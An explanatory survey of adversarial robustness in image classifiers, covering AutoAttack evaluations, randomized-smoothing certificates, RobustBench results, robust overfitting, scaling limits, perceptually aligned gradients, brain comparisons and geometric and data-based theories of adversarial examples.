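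The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy over 43 networks was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD, which adapts its step size. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public benchmark built on AutoAttack, gives a small example of how the attacks combine. A network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of them, and APGD-DLR then fooled it on one of the remaining 27. This left a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

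In the original evaluation, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 networks. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack can still substantially overestimate robustness. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) ran it with more steps and restarts, and the robust accuracy of a defence called SODEF fell by about nine more points, while the other defences lost very little.

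### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound because they are proofs. These proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, but in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found a way to obtain them without analysing the network.

They build a new classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f for the label of each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, g returns the same label for every image within ℓ2 distance

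$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero at p = 0.5 and increases with p.

The formula comes from finding the worst classifier f that could produce this vote. Moving x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The winning label loses votes fastest if f assigns it to everything on one side of a flat boundary and x moves straight towards the other side. For a fraction p of the cloud to be on the winning side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so a shift of that length puts x on the boundary and splits the vote evenly. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other f with the same p does worse, so nobody can improve the radius without knowing more about f.

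If σ is 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "frog", the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change of ℓ2 length below 0.64 can then alter the answer. With 99% of the vote the radius would be 1.16, and with 60% it would be only 0.13. In practice p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and a cautious lower estimate of p, which here would be about 0.897 and would reduce the radius to 0.63. With this estimate, the chance that the certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%.

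More noise increases the radius for a given share of the vote, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers the winning class's share. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified under any ℓ2 change below 0.5. The certificate applies only to g, and evaluating g takes thousands of runs of f for each image.

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it is the same in every direction, so the effect of a shift depends only on its ℓ2 length. To cover an ℓ∞ budget, the certified radius must reach the corners of the budget's cube, which for CIFAR-10 and 8/255 are at ℓ2 distance 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the winning class then needs 99.975% of the vote. The frog's radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, so the same radius guarantees less than 0.5/255.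 But a stronger attack can't break a certificate, and researchers have extended smoothing to image watermarks for that reason.

### The RobustBench tables

Most current robustness scores come from attacking the network. RobustBench ranks published networks by robust accuracy on fixed datasets and perturbation budgets, and Croce and colleagues restrict which networks they accept to exclude the most common kinds of gradient masking. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and classify without solving an optimisation problem. They also invite attacks adapted to individual networks. The official tables show the AutoAttack result beside the "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower if another attack has fooled the network on more images.

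These are the top entries:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |

In the same tables, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-50 has 76.52% on ImageNet, but both have 0% robust accuracy. The figures come from a version of the benchmark's software that the package index Ecosyste.ms dates to 11 April 2025. The RobustBench website had the same CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leader on 2 April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July that the newest network in the benchmark dated from 2024.

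Robustness scores have risen considerably. A RobustBench table from 2020 lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they measured with PGD, and the top entry at the time at 65.87%. Four published defences near the bottom of the table had clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but accuracies of only 0% to 1.35% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack still overestimates some of the best entries. MeanSparse is an operator that researchers add to a network after adversarial training. It removes small variations of the network's internal features around their mean, and a step that removes small variations has no gradient there. These are the robust accuracies with and without it:

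| Dataset and budget | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

Bunzel ranks the networks by AutoAttack alone, and so names MeanSparse as the most robust in all four settings. RobustBench also reports lower values for MeanSparse, which it attributes on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR tables to APGD combined with BPDA. With the lower values, MeanSparse's apparent gain of two or three points becomes a small loss in every row.

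Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, which papers on robustness rarely report. Where he could find the clean accuracy of the same architecture after standard training, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 4.0 under ℓ2, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Some theorists argue that part of this loss is unavoidable, but it has fallen, and the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The best ImageNet classifier of any kind reached 91.0%.

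A high rank in these tables doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary disturbances either. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but not with every kind. In an example by Croce and colleagues, a standard network correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%.

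### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training is also more prone to overfitting than standard training. In standard training, a network can usually keep training long after it fits its training images perfectly without losing test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They measured this on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

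The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out data peaks. Rice and colleagues reported that ordinary PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improved training methods published up to then. The current tables are consistent with this: their early-stopped CIFAR-10 network has 53.42% robust accuracy, against 53.08% for TRADES, a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy in its loss. The comparison isn't exact, because their network is twice as wide. The cause of robust overfitting is still disputed, and one proposed explanation concerns the features that the network uses.

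### More data, more computation and a possible ceiling

If a network overfits because it trains on the same images too many times, new images should help. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the leading methods add synthetic ones from a generative model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can improve robustness. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and used almost every image only once.

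They fitted the resulting loss with a formula in the number of weights N and the number of images D:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces E′. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by their FID, a statistical distance from real images that is zero for a perfect generator. The fitted E′ is 0.56 for images from one good generator, with an FID of 1.76, and would fall to 0.48 for images from a perfect one. This loss combines clean and adversarial errors, so it doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

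According to the formula, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic data is good. By that standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million. A larger run then reached 73.71%, which is still the top result in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table.

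Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. Their record network used a little over 10²¹. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates over almost nine powers of ten, and it applies only to the kind of network and training they tested.

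To find out why there should be a ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the altered versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling.

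Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

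Tramèr and colleagues had thought networks weren't yet robust enough for changes of the true label to matter on tasks harder than MNIST. Judging by the 727 images, the true label now changes for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at the standard budget of 8/255. When a network changes its answer on those images, the benchmark counts an error even though the network may be right.

The size of the effect is less certain. Only three colleagues were tested. They scored only about 25 points higher on the clean versions of the 2,629 images and still got roughly one in ten wrong, so the attack isn't responsible for all of their errors. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, because the altered images were made to fool one particular network, and another network would have produced a different set.

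The record has held since 2024. This fits the forecast of slow progress, but the benchmark includes no network newer than 2024, so the record may also have held because researchers stopped submitting to it.

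## What changes in a network's features after adversarial training?

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy and also changes what a network responds to. One sign is the sparser attributions that Chalasani and colleagues found. Researchers see other signs when they examine the network's gradients, reconstruct images from its internal activity, or reuse it for a new task. In most of this research, a "feature" is one of the numbers that a network computes in its penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Together, these numbers are the network's representation of the image.

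### Readable gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a picture. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients but did no other processing. The picture looks like noise for networks with standard training, but for adversarially trained networks it follows edges and other parts of the object that a person would pick out.

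Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. For CIFAR-10, they trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 and then attacked with a budget of up to 4.7. The standard network's adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original photographs, while those of the robust networks often looked like members of another class. This is some evidence against gradient masking, because following the gradient leads to a meaningful change in the image. They judged the pictures by eye and called their gradient experiments exploratory.

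Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They also found these gradients under randomized smoothing, so adversarial training isn't the only way to produce them.

### Representation inversion

A ResNet-50 turns an ImageNet picture of 150,528 pixel values into a representation of 2,048 numbers. Many different images must therefore have nearly the same representation, and it matters which ones. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, investigated this by inversion. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and used gradient descent to find the change δ that brings the two representations R as close together as possible:

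$$\min_\delta \; \| R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \|_2$$

When a source image is altered until its representation in a standard network nearly matches a target image's, it usually still looks like the source. A picture of a dog can thus have almost the same representation as a picture of a bird. If the network was adversarially trained under an ℓ2 budget, the altered image comes to resemble the target, whatever the source. This holds even when the source is random noise, and for targets from classes that weren't in the training data.

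Engstrom and colleagues then limited the length of the perturbation δ. The standard network's representation could get close to the target's with very little change to the image, but the robust network's could do so only when the limit was far larger than the budget used in training. Any explanation of adversarial training has to account for this, because training with small perturbations changed the network's behaviour well outside the region those perturbations cover.

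Individual features also become easier to visualise. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted an image to make one number in the network's representation as large as possible. Robust networks produced recognisable patterns, with the same feature giving the same kind of pattern from different starting images, whereas the results for standard networks often looked meaningless.

Feather and colleagues (2023) used a similar method but asked people to identify the resulting images. For more than a dozen architectures, they made images that match a photograph's activations at a chosen layer, as *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes. People could partly recognise images matched at early layers, but their accuracy was close to chance for deeper layers. Of the remedies tested, adversarial training improved recognition most but didn't fully restore it. Inverting a robust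 network therefore gives more recognisable images than inverting a standard one, but less reliably than one would expect from a few well-chosen examples.

### Transfer to other tasks

In transfer learning, a network trained on one dataset, usually ImageNet, is the starting point for another task. One method keeps the network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its representation. Fine-tuning continues to train all the weights on the new task, which takes more compute.

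Robust networks classify ImageNet less accurately than standard ones, and earlier work had found that more accurate networks transfer better. They might therefore be expected to transfer worse. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 datasets with networks trained under various ℓ2 budgets. These are the accuracies for six of the datasets:

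| Target dataset | Fixed network: standard | Fixed network: robust | Fine-tuned: standard | Fine-tuned: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

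On the other six datasets, the robust networks scored between 0.1 and 2.8 points higher than the standard network with their weights fixed. After fine-tuning, the difference ranged from 0.1 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The best robust networks were also better starting points than the standard one for detecting and outlining objects.

A less accurate source network can transfer better. For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 65.26% to 50.05% but raised accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from 95.86% to 96.91%. However, among networks trained with the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately, while adversarial training increases robustness and lowers accuracy.

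The size of the gain depends on the images. Salman and colleagues found that the best training budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and must be enlarged for an ImageNet network, which spreads every detail over many pixels. When the researchers shrank the other datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy depended on the budget in much the same way as for CIFAR. They suggest that large budgets suit tasks with coarse differences between classes. If two classes differed by only one faint pixel, a network trained to ignore changes of that size couldn't tell them apart. The gains of 14 and 21 points on the CIFAR datasets are therefore a poor guide to how much robust features help with sharp photographs.

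### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that all these changes happen because a network that has to ignore small perturbations, which people don't notice, is pushed towards the features that people use. Recent studies have tested this idea against brain recordings, with mixed results.

The agreement between robust features and the brain is clearest in V1 and V2, the first two areas of the visual cortex. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that networks with ℓ2 adversarial training predict responses in both areas significantly better than those with standard training. The robust network in that comparison, an AlexNet, ranks third of 450 models for one set of V2 recordings on Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare networks with brains and behaviour. Robust features also help with the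 reverse problem of working out from brain scans what a person is seeing. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports better results with an adversarially robust version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

The evidence is less consistent in later visual areas, which are more involved in recognising objects. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two such areas in macaques, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. The nine networks were similar to one another, with a correlation of 0.69, but differed from networks with standard training and from the monkeys.

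Robust networks have a larger advantage in experiments that try to control neurons than in those that only predict their responses. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing networks by how well images designed with them can steer neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, a standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted responses to natural photographs almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to design images that should raise or lower a neuron's firing in steps, and the robust network's images controlled the firing much more precisely. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes similar success with an adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer, whose images looked more "shape-like" than the "texture-like" images from other networks. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere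 (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, found the same pattern in human hearing, where a robust network's advantage appeared only with artificial sounds. Tests on natural images or sounds alone may therefore miss a real improvement.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 networks on 106 Brain-Score tests of similarity to biological vision and found that average scores predicted adversarial robustness only weakly. The average on tests against neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. The average on tests of behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation budget, and many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness at larger budgets. The best predictors were tests of V1 and V2 responses to textures,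 and tests of whether a network classifies an object by its shape when the texture suggests another class. The ℓ∞ budgets were at most 1/255, so the results mostly concern differences between weakly robust networks.

### Do robust networks categorise images as people do?

A network can share some of the visual system's sensitivities and still differ from people in how it distinguishes a lion from a golden retriever. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences directly. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and, for each pair, searched for images that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes. The search adjusted the input of an image generator rather than individual pixels, so that the results would contain object-like forms. Sixty people then chose between the two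 classes for 1,008 images, with ten judgements per image.

On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each classifier matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would (50%). The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people agreed.

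These figures sound worse for robust networks than they are. Each image gets different labels from two classifiers, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and the four scores must average about 50%. The useful finding is that no classifier did much better than the others. In a simulation, a classifier with human-like boundaries scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images made to target it, so the test could have identified such a classifier if one had been among the four.

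Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. Their responses matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

The experiment included no networks with standard training, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people. An earlier experiment suggests that it does. As Reznik and colleagues recount, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made images that standard and robust networks classified differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and people tended to agree with the robust network. Robust features can fairly be called more human-like than standard ones, but calling them simply "human-like" claims too much. Adversarial training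 constrains the network only near its training images, so it doesn't directly determine where the class boundaries lie elsewhere.

### Gradients and the image manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain readable gradients without assuming that the network works like a person. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Srinivas and colleagues treat this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Small changes along the surface turn one plausible image into another, and changes perpendicular to it only add something like static.

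Suppose that a small random change u has variance σ² in every direction. It alters a network's output f by about ∇f · u, whose mean square is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the part of u perpendicular to the manifold remains, the mean square is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the perpendicular part of the gradient. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity off the manifold}}{\text{total sensitivity}} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

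For small noise, a network is therefore relatively insensitive to changes off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. If CIFAR-10 images varied locally in only 30 of their 3,072 dimensions, a gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 1% of its squared length along the manifold and would look like noise to a person.

Adversarial training treats all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why it should favour those along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues base their explanation on a simpler method, which adds a penalty on ‖∇f‖² to the loss. The network has to remain sensitive along the manifold because its output must change between a frog and a truck. But all the training images lie on the manifold, so the network can lose its sensitivity in other directions without fitting the labels any worse. Srinivas and colleagues don't prove that this happens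 in deep networks.

The best possible classifier ignores any part of an image that is irrelevant to its label, such as a background that doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. Srinivas and colleagues prove that this classifier's gradients lie on what they call the signal manifold. Unlike the manifold of all plausible images, it includes only variation relevant to the label. To test the idea, they added a meaningless letter "A" to MNIST images. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger.

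They also trained CIFAR-10 networks to different levels of robustness by several methods and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As robustness increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Over the same range, the networks' gradients became more similar, as measured by LPIPS, to those of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

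*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found a much weaker effect when it compared whole regions of image space instead of gradients at single images. It measured how well the main directions of variation in natural images line up with those of the region a network assigns to a class. The alignment was at chance for standard networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones. A network's gradient at a photograph can therefore look sensible even though the network's classes extend in many directions that natural images don't.

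### When readable gradients and robustness come apart

The link between gradients and robustness also runs partly in the other direction. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients, which made them significantly more robust. Robustness increased with better alignment, and adding their objective to existing adversarial training methods improved those too.

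But Srinivas and colleagues found that robustness makes gradients more readable only up to a point. When they pushed training for robustness further, the networks also became less sensitive along the manifold. Clean accuracy then dropped steeply, and the gradients became less readable again. The same decline appeared in adversarially trained networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 pixels. In the CIFAR-10 measurements, "robustness" means that the output changes little under random noise, which isn't the same as robust accuracy. A network that gives every image the same output would be perfectly robust in this sense but useless as a classifier. The experiment therefore shows that less sensitive networks don't always have more readable gradients, but it doesn't show that gradients become less readable while robust accuracy is still rising.

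Gradients can also change without any change in robustness. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) showed that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class score. The added function cancels when the network converts scores to probabilities, so predictions stay the same on both clean and attacked images. But the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of the added function, which could be designed to look like an object or like noise. The gradient of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues displayed, doesn't change because it depends only on the probabilities. A readable picture made from the gradient of a class score is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own.

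## Can high dimension or too little data explain the vulnerability?

Several explanations of adversarial examples need no theory of features. They attribute the examples to the arithmetic of long sums, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of training images, or the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where a network's predicted class changes. Each has to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, and why adversarial training makes a network far more robust even though its architecture, the number of pixels and the training photographs stay the same.

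### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas an earlier guess was that they are too non-linear, with tiny pockets of error scattered among the correct answers. Researchers build networks mostly from parts that behave almost linearly, because this makes training easier. In a linear sum, the tiny changes that an ℓ∞ attack makes to the input values add up to a total that grows with the number of values.

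To support this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit step by step in the FGSM direction and plotted the ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Errors therefore fill broad regions, and a direction that fools one network should fool another with a similar gradient. They proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task, which would also explain why the networks agree on the wrong label. As a control, they used a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose output is high only near particular points. When both models were wrong, the RBF network gave the deep network's label 54.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the linear classifier. The gap supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is high for a model chosen for being non-linear. They concluded that the RBF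 network must be partly linear too.

The hypothesis also explains how adversarial training could help. Unlike a purely linear model, a network with a hidden layer can keep its output constant around every training image and still give different images different outputs, but standard training doesn't reward it for doing so.

The role of dimension is less clear, because the evidence for the correct class is also a sum over all the pixels. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, each pixel favoured the correct class by less than the attacker could change it. The margin and the damage both grew with √d, so the attack would have succeeded in any dimension. High dimension matters indirectly, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can be very accurate even when the evidence in each is weaker than the attack. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes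 a related objection, that the ε an attacker needs depends on the image's distance from the boundary. It also claims that linear models don't suffer from adversarial examples at all, which is hard to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s, whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are also less linear than the hypothesis suggests. Many are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a step in the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a step in a random direction. The paper concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation, which goes too far because the slope may change little from one region to the next. But the slope clearly does change within the budget, or Mądry and colleagues' network trained on FGSM images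 would not have dropped to 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Linearity explains why attacks are easy to find and why many of them transfer, but not why standard training produces networks that rely on such weak evidence.

### Concentration of measure

Some researchers have argued that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier that isn't perfect. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this with an artificial task, in which a network classifies points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran PGD but kept each point on its own sphere, so that its true label couldn't change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas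 the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

The explanation is a property of high-dimensional spheres called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Whichever direction one calls north, nearly the whole surface is therefore close to the equator. Suppose that a classifier's errors fill 1% of the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a set must grow when one adds all the points near it, the errors are furthest from everything else on average when they form a cap around a pole. But a cap with 1% of the surface begins only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is about that far from an error. For a classifier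 with accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. Even if errors fill only a ten-millionth of the sphere, this is just 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and found that their errors were nearly as far away as the formula allows.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an image that gets another label, with probability at least

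$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to the density of uniform random noise. If the class consisted of such noise, U would be 1, and 99.97% of its images would be misclassified or within distance 1 of an image assigned another label.

### Do natural images meet the assumptions?

U is enormous for natural images because they are nothing like uniform noise. If a class of CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over half the range of every pixel value, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, or 37 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Real classes are far more concentrated, so their U is even larger. The formula is the same for ℓ∞ attacks, but a budget above 1 is meaningless there because no pixel value can change by more than 1.

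Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. After standard training, classifiers for the larger images were much easier to fool. Yet the researchers proved that doubling the width of the images doubles the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier. The ℓ2 length of the images also doubles, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image. Adversarially trained classifiers behaved consistently with this result. Digits enlarged to 56 pixels wide have 3,136 pixel values, slightly more than CIFAR-10 images, but classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the images rather than their dimension.

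Even on MNIST, networks' errors are much closer to the data than geometry requires. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance to its nearest error was 1.3. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data, and the average distance to that set was 6.59.

On the spheres, the only way to push errors further away is to make fewer of them. But on photographs, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made more errors on clean images than the standard one, and its errors were still further from most images. Concentration of measure also doesn't predict that adversarial examples will transfer between classifiers, because it implies that each classifier has an error near each image, but not that any two classifiers share errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the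 sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes a version of this argument without assumptions about natural images, by applying the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian noise added to an image. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then at least half of the copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an image it misclassifies. This links adversarial examples to a more ordinary weakness, errors on noisy images, but doesn't explain why networks make those errors.

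Geometry doesn't fully explain the spheres task either, because a robust solution exists and whether a network learns it depends partly on how much data it has. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly when given unlimited data. With a million examples, its test error was too low to measure, but most of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were outside the correct range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the spheres robustly based on which points are close to one another.

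### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used a simple model to calculate how much more training data a classifier needs to be robust. The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown vector with d entries of typical size 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which is proportional to d^(1/4) and can be several times larger than the signal.

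One labelled example (x, y) is enough to learn an accurate classifier, with weight vector w = yx. The weak signals add up over all d entries while the noise mostly cancels, so the error rate is at most 1%. But w also contains the noise from that example. An ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin in proportion to ‖w‖₁, most of which comes from this noise. The signal gives a margin of about d and the attack removes about εσd, so the classifier fails once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, which reduces the attack's effect to about εσd/√n. The classifier then withstands the attack only if n is at least about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

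Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has a robust error of nearly one half, about the same as always giving the same answer. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the gap between the number of examples needed for standard and robust learning therefore grows as √d for a fixed ε, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image.

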